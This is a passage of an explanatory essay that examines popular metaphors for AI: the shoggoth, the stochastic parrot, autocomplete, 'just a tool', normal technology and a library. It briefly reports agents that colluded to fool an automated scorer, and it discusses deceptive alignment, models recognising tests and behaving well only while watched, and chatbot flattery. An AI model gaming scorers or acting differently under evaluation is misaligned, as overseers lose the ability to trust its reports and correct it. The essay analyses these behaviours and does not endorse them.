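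He also estimates how long this unevenness might last. If the hardest skill needs 10ˣ times as much computing power as the easiest, and progress comes mainly from scale and cheaper chips, the period in which neither humans nor AI are better at everything lasts about 7x years. A thousandfold gap (x = 3) would make it 21 years. Better algorithms and larger budgets could make it much shorter, so the estimate is only weak evidence that the period will be long.

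A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a popular cartoon, it stands for a language model, and a small smiling mask stands for the friendly manner added by later training. Barak jokes that the metaphor is perfect because nobody knows what shoggoths are, so everyone can agree with it. People have used it to support opposite conclusions. The blogger Scott Alexander uses it for a system that has no personality of its own and can imitate anyone. Others see a creature that hides its real aims behind the mask, much like Yudkowsky's image of an unseen actress playing a character. If Alexander's reading is right, there are no hidden aims to fear, though the system might still imitate someone dangerous. The metaphor can't settle which reading is right, but experiments that look for preferences outside the assistant's own answers, like the one with the coin toss,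 might.

### One question, three answers

Will a model that helps people in training keep helping them when it has options it never had before, such as running a company unsupervised? Comparisons with evolution, animals and aliens each suggest a different answer.

| Source | What happened there | Answer for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | People gained contraception and had fewer children | No, it will pursue whatever used to accompany helping |
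| Dog breeding | Retrievers stay gentle in homes their breeders never saw | Yes |
| Upbringing | Adults keep some of the rules they grew up with and drop others | In part |

All three statements about the sources are true, so checking them doesn't help us choose between the comparisons. The sources differ in what happened when the desired trait occurred without the traits that usually accompany it, or the reverse. Our ancestors had no reliable contraception, so selection did little to favour a desire for children over a desire for sex. Breeders could see which dogs bit people and stop breeding from them. Parents catch some of their children's bad behaviour, but they also reward some good excuses for it.

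The same difference can be put in numbers for an AI. Suppose that the most helpful answer and the most pleasing answer differ in a fraction d of training tasks. In a fraction c of those, the graders give the point to the helpful answer, and otherwise they give it to the pleasing one. On all other tasks, both aims earn the point. A model that always tries to help then outscores one that always tries to please by an average of

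d × (2c − 1)

If d, the share of training cases in which helping and pleasing diverge, is 0, as it nearly was for contraception, the two aims score equally and the scores cannot determine which one the model acquires. If d is 0.1 and c, the share of those cases in which training favored helping, is 0.9, helping scores 0.08 higher, much as breeding favored gentleness in retrievers. If d is 0.1 and c is only 0.3, pleasing scores 0.04 higher. The result therefore depends on how training scored the cases in which the aims diverged. Developers can estimate c by having experts regrade a sample of the training tasks. The flattery that Yudkowsky and Soares describe suggests that c was too low for some chatbots.

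This shows which aim training favoured, but not how far that aim extends beyond the training tasks. Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to seize power and watch what it does, and a capable model may recognise a staged one. But they can leave one kind of conflict between helping and pleasing out of training, then test the model on it. Repeating this with conflicts less and less like the training tasks would show how quickly the helpful behaviour breaks down, which we can't learn from facts about dogs or contraception.

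## Comparisons that make AI look weak or safe

People usually compare AI to a parrot, a phone's autocomplete or a hammer to deflate claims about it, rather than to warn about it as they do with a chimpanzee or an alien. The deflating comparisons start from something true about how developers train AI systems or who controls them. They go wrong when people infer that such systems can't do anything difficult or work towards a goal, because by late 2026 AI systems had done both. The comparison with earlier technologies such as electricity is harder to dismiss, because much of the case for it rests on evidence about AI itself.

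### Kasparov's two forecasts

In 1989, an interviewer pointed out to Kasparov that computers had already beaten two top grandmasters. Kasparov answered that a machine would always remain a tool. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he also called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous, said that no machine would ever beat him, and asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or conducting the interview.

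Kasparov's prediction meets all four conditions for an error. A tool helps a player prepare but doesn't outplay him. Kasparov assumed the same of every future computer, and his claim of "never" depended on that assumption. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that the assumption was false.

His second forecast, after he won the 1996 match, was better reasoned. He wrote that he had avoided giving Deep Blue any concrete goal to calculate towards, because without one it drifted and got into trouble. He concluded that its intelligence was real but inflexible, and that he probably had "a few years left". He based this forecast on six games against Deep Blue rather than on a metaphor, but it was still wrong. He lost the rematch 15 months later to a version with faster chips and more chess knowledge, which shows that evidence about one version of a system can go out of date quickly.

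Kasparov was partly right about intuition. The strongest chess programs today, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates positions without searching ahead, and they play worse without the network.

### Parrots and autocomplete

The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the best-known deflating metaphor, the "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they go together in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They meant the paper as a warning about biased training data, environmental costs, and people who trust text because it is fluent. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the phrase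 was shorthand for this wider critique, and became a theory of what AI can do only when people reused it without the rest of the critique.

Calling a language model a "parrot" or "autocomplete" combines two claims, that it learned to predict text and that it doesn't understand what the text means, with the inference that it can produce only shallow rearrangements of what it has read.

The claim about training is true of the first and longest stage. But predicting one fragment at a time puts no limit on how good the resulting text can be. For any way of producing texts made of fragments x₁ to xₙ, the laws of probability give

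P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Calling a language model "autocomplete" describes it as producing text one word at a time, but a mathematician writing a proof does that too. A phone's suggestions are shallow because its model is small and considers few words. A large model completing "4,817 × 263 =" may never have seen that product, in which case it can predict the digits reliably only by working them out. A language model may have limits that come from its size or training data, but the word "autocomplete" is not evidence of where those limits are.

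Developers also do more than train models to predict human text. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 1,000, so its typical answer is worthless. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent for 1,000 attempts and 99 per cent for 5,000. Developers can then reward the successful attempts in training, so that later attempts succeed more often. Lin gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without imitating human games. The method works best where a program can check the answers, and much less well where people disagree about what a good answer is.

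#### From arithmetic to VP ≠ VNP

Some experts did infer that abilities would stay shallow. In 2020, Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. The same year, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, answered two-digit additions correctly every time when its prompt included a few worked examples.

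A much harder test came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a table with 20 rows, each formula has more than two quintillion terms. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains that Anthropic's proof puts the number of steps for a table with n rows at no less than about

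2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A practical shortcut would need at most nᵏ steps for some fixed k, which equals 2^(k × log n) with logarithms to base 2. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) overtakes any fixed multiple of log n, so no such shortcut exists.

张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that translation into Lean certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally require.

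Fortnow notes that diagonalisation, one of the proof's main techniques, is familiar, and Aaronson calls it the oldest trick in the book. But the proof makes essentially no use of the algebraic geometry that mathematicians had developed for this problem over decades. Even if the proof only rearranges human ideas, it settled a question that had defeated specialists for more than 40 years, so the claim that AI only rearranges ideas is no longer a reason to expect little of it.

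Aaronson also describes a new algorithm, published the same day, for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its three human authors say that AI generated all the main ideas and that they checked and simplified the result. In *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Aaronson reports that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem she had worked on since about 2009.

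It is still reasonable to predict limits. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle the more famous question of P versus NP soon, because the new proof supplies no technique for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. He considers the problem out of reach "for man or machine". Aaronson is less sure. Fortnow may be wrong, as Kasparov was, but he bases his forecast on the mathematics of the problem rather than on an assumption that machines are inferior to people.

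#### What Bender holds now

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, written before these proofs appeared, Bender (2026) maintains that chatbots are fundamentally "only manipulating linguistic form" and calls their apparent intelligence a parlor trick. She says that people understand language by working out what the writer must have been trying to convey, which requires them to imagine a mind behind the words, and that they do this automatically, even when a program produced the words.

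Bender's main example is ELIZA, a program from 1966 that followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender suggests that researchers who report "reasoning" in language models may be making a similar mistake about a system that repeatedly outputs likely words. She also objects to the term "AI" because it groups unrelated technologies together, so a fluent chatbot makes the others seem more credible.

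The ELIZA effect can explain why a chatbot seems sympathetic to people who imagine a mind behind its text, but not why Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, accepts a proof. Bender's claim about understanding could still be true, because a language model might manipulate symbols without understanding them, as Lean does, but on a much larger scale. If so, a system can settle famous problems without understanding, and its lack of understanding is no reason to think it weak.

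Her warning still matters for answers that nobody can check as strictly as a proof. A model that can write a valid proof may also give fluent, false medical advice. Bender is mainly concerned about surveillance, exploited workers and companies that avoid responsibility, so anyone who cites the parrot to show that AI is harmless draws a conclusion she rejects. Lin makes the related point that treating models as mere parrots leads people to underestimate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

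### Just a tool

People who call AI "just a tool" are often making a sound point about responsibility, because people build AI systems, choose where to use them and profit from them. Bender describes how Albania's prime minister announced in 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide who won public contracts, supposedly to prevent corruption. She argues that if those decisions require judgement, the officials who hand them over are avoiding a duty that voters gave them. Calling Diella a tool makes it easier to see that they are avoiding it.

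The same thinking can correct exaggerated stories. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling a television audience that GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, so it hired a human online to solve it. Harari left out that researchers had set up the exercise to see what GPT-4 would do, and that one of them carried out its instructions on the web.

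The error is to infer that AI systems can't act towards ends because hammers can't. A language model by itself only produces text, but developers now routinely place it inside a program that works as follows:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it can use, such as searching the web or running code.
2. The model produces text that includes a command.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input.
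4. The model produces its next command in light of that result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

According to Lin, next-word prediction can work as a policy for choosing actions in this loop. The loop can also make a model much more capable. GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. So people who judge a model by its chat answers may underestimate what it can do as an agent.

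Agents in 2026 choose many of their own steps. They complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. In OpenAI's system, agents worked together to fool an automated scorer, using a method that wasn't in their instructions. A hammer doesn't look for another way to drive a nail when the first way fails. The tool comparison therefore fails the fourth part of the test whenever someone uses it to show that AI can't pursue a goal.

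*Three frameworks for AI mentality* usefully illustrates the difference between older and newer models with the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse". Each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, so the result has no single author. Models that haven't been further trained to act as assistants resemble this because they drift between voices and purposes. That training makes a model steadier and harder to dismiss as a patchwork, but steadiness within a conversation isn't the same as having a lasting goal.

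Even if AI were only a tool, that wouldn't make it safe. A runaway lawn mower is a tool, and so are the weapons and viruses that people fear AI will help others make.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most careful case for a reassuring comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI's effects will probably unfold over decades, that people can stay in control without drastic measures, and that we should not think of AI as a separate species. They still treat AI as important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

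Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is with the electrification of factories. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and ways of working around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons that concern AI directly, so their conclusion that AI will spread slowly does not rest on the comparison with electricity alone.

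| Claim | Support that doesn't need the comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take decades to transform most work | Organisations and safety rules change slowly, and mistakes in places like hospitals are costly | People can adopt AI before their employers do, and AI companies can use it at once |
| AI won't greatly outperform trained people at predicting elections or persuading people to act against their interests | Chance limits how well anyone can do | The limit doesn't apply to mathematics, programming or other work where chance matters little |
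| People can control AI without first making its aims reliable | Engineers can restrict and monitor a system, and try it on minor tasks first | A capable system may behave well only while it is on a minor task |

Two medical experiments that Lin describes support the first claim. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, which wasn't a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their views. Doctors who worked this way scored 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources. As in the factories, improving how people worked mattered as much as giving them the technology.

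#### The critics' replies

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply by Scott Alexander and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. It argues that AI is already spreading quickly because individuals can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to redesign their workplace. It also rejects the idea that progress has a natural speed limit, and questions whether people could control a superintelligent system whose aims conflicted with theirs.

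Scientific publishing, where AI spread faster than institutions could respond, supports their point about individuals. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70 per cent of journals had adopted policies on AI, mostly requiring authors to disclose its use. AI-assisted writing still increased, authors rarely disclosed it, and it was not detectably less common in journals with a policy than in those without one.

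The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also show how much an AI company can do before anyone else adopts its system. No hospital or factory had to adopt the version of Claude that found Anthropic's proof. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a proof quickly and nobody needs a licence to attempt one. A new drug still has to go through trials in patients, however fast an AI system designs it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for medicine but weak for research that a company can do on its own computers.

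If the danger of takeover comes from AI systems that speed up AI research inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. Slow adoption gives more protection against an AI that would need factories, laboratories or power stations to do harm, because people would first have to connect the AI to them.

The control claim has a different weakness. Engineers build trust in most machines by trying them on minor tasks, and a bridge performs the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. But some AI models can recognise tests and adjust to them. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this possibility, usually called deceptive alignment, and treat it as an engineering problem that better evaluation and monitoring can address. They may be right, but the record of earlier technologies is no evidence of that, since bridges and motors never posed the problem.

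Both sides have since clarified what they disagree about. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in a September 2025 guide to their essay that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November, they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* team in the magazine Asterisk. Both groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't infer from the word "technology" that every future AI system must be safe. Much of the remaining dispute is about how soon strong AGI will exist and how quickly it could have large effects.

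### A mind or a library

The education researcher Neil Selwyn summarises Mitchell's essay *The Metaphors of Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, November 2024) in NEPC's *AI … Minding Our Language*. By his account, she argues that the more people assume AI thinks as humans do, the more comfortable they become with giving it human rights and responsibilities. They may then let chatbots replace counsellors, or treat a program's exam results as they would a student's.

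The mind metaphor can make AI seem safer as well as more dangerous. People who imagine a human-like mind may fear that it will scheme against us, but they may also trust a chatbot with patients because it passed a medical exam. The same assumption would lead them to expect a model that can do hard calculus to manage easy calculus. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell acknowledges AI systems' Olympiad gold medals and contributions to science before turning to the story that true artificial intelligence has finally arrived.

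The metaphor of a language model as an individual mind also affects arguments about copyright. IGC Publishing's blog post *The Language of AI* (2025) is a rare example of a writer noticing the metaphor in their own reasoning. The writer had argued that an AI that uses freely available text to answer questions does little that a human reader doesn't do, but recognised after reading Mitchell's essay that this argument presupposes the metaphor. A company copies millions of works to train a model and then sells access to it, which no ordinary reader does. Those differences may or may not matter in law, but a court has to consider them, and the comparison with a reader leaves them out.

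In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot's false information, a tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the airline. Lin notes that the tribunal held the airline liable. If it had treated the chatbot as a person who made its own mistake, the passenger might have had nobody to sue.

The main alternative is to treat language models as "cultural technologies", which, like libraries, give people access to what others have written. In a 2025 book review, Mitchell contrasts this view with the idea that models are intelligent agents. She points out that nobody would say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any person alive. If models are cultural technologies, the natural questions are whose writing they draw on, who controls access to them, and whether what people learn from them is true.

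Comparing a language model to a library can prompt good questions, but it can also mislead people about risk. A library does nothing until a reader comes in, and it never sends emails or runs code. Programs now carry out language models' commands, so people who rely on the comparison may wrongly conclude that a model can't take harmful actions.

Selwyn reports that Mitchell wants metaphors that present AI accurately, as a computational exercise in simulating specific tasks. The word "simulating" also needs care, because whether a simulation has real effects depends on the task. Unlike a simulated storm, which makes nobody wet, a simulated chess player can beat the world champion.
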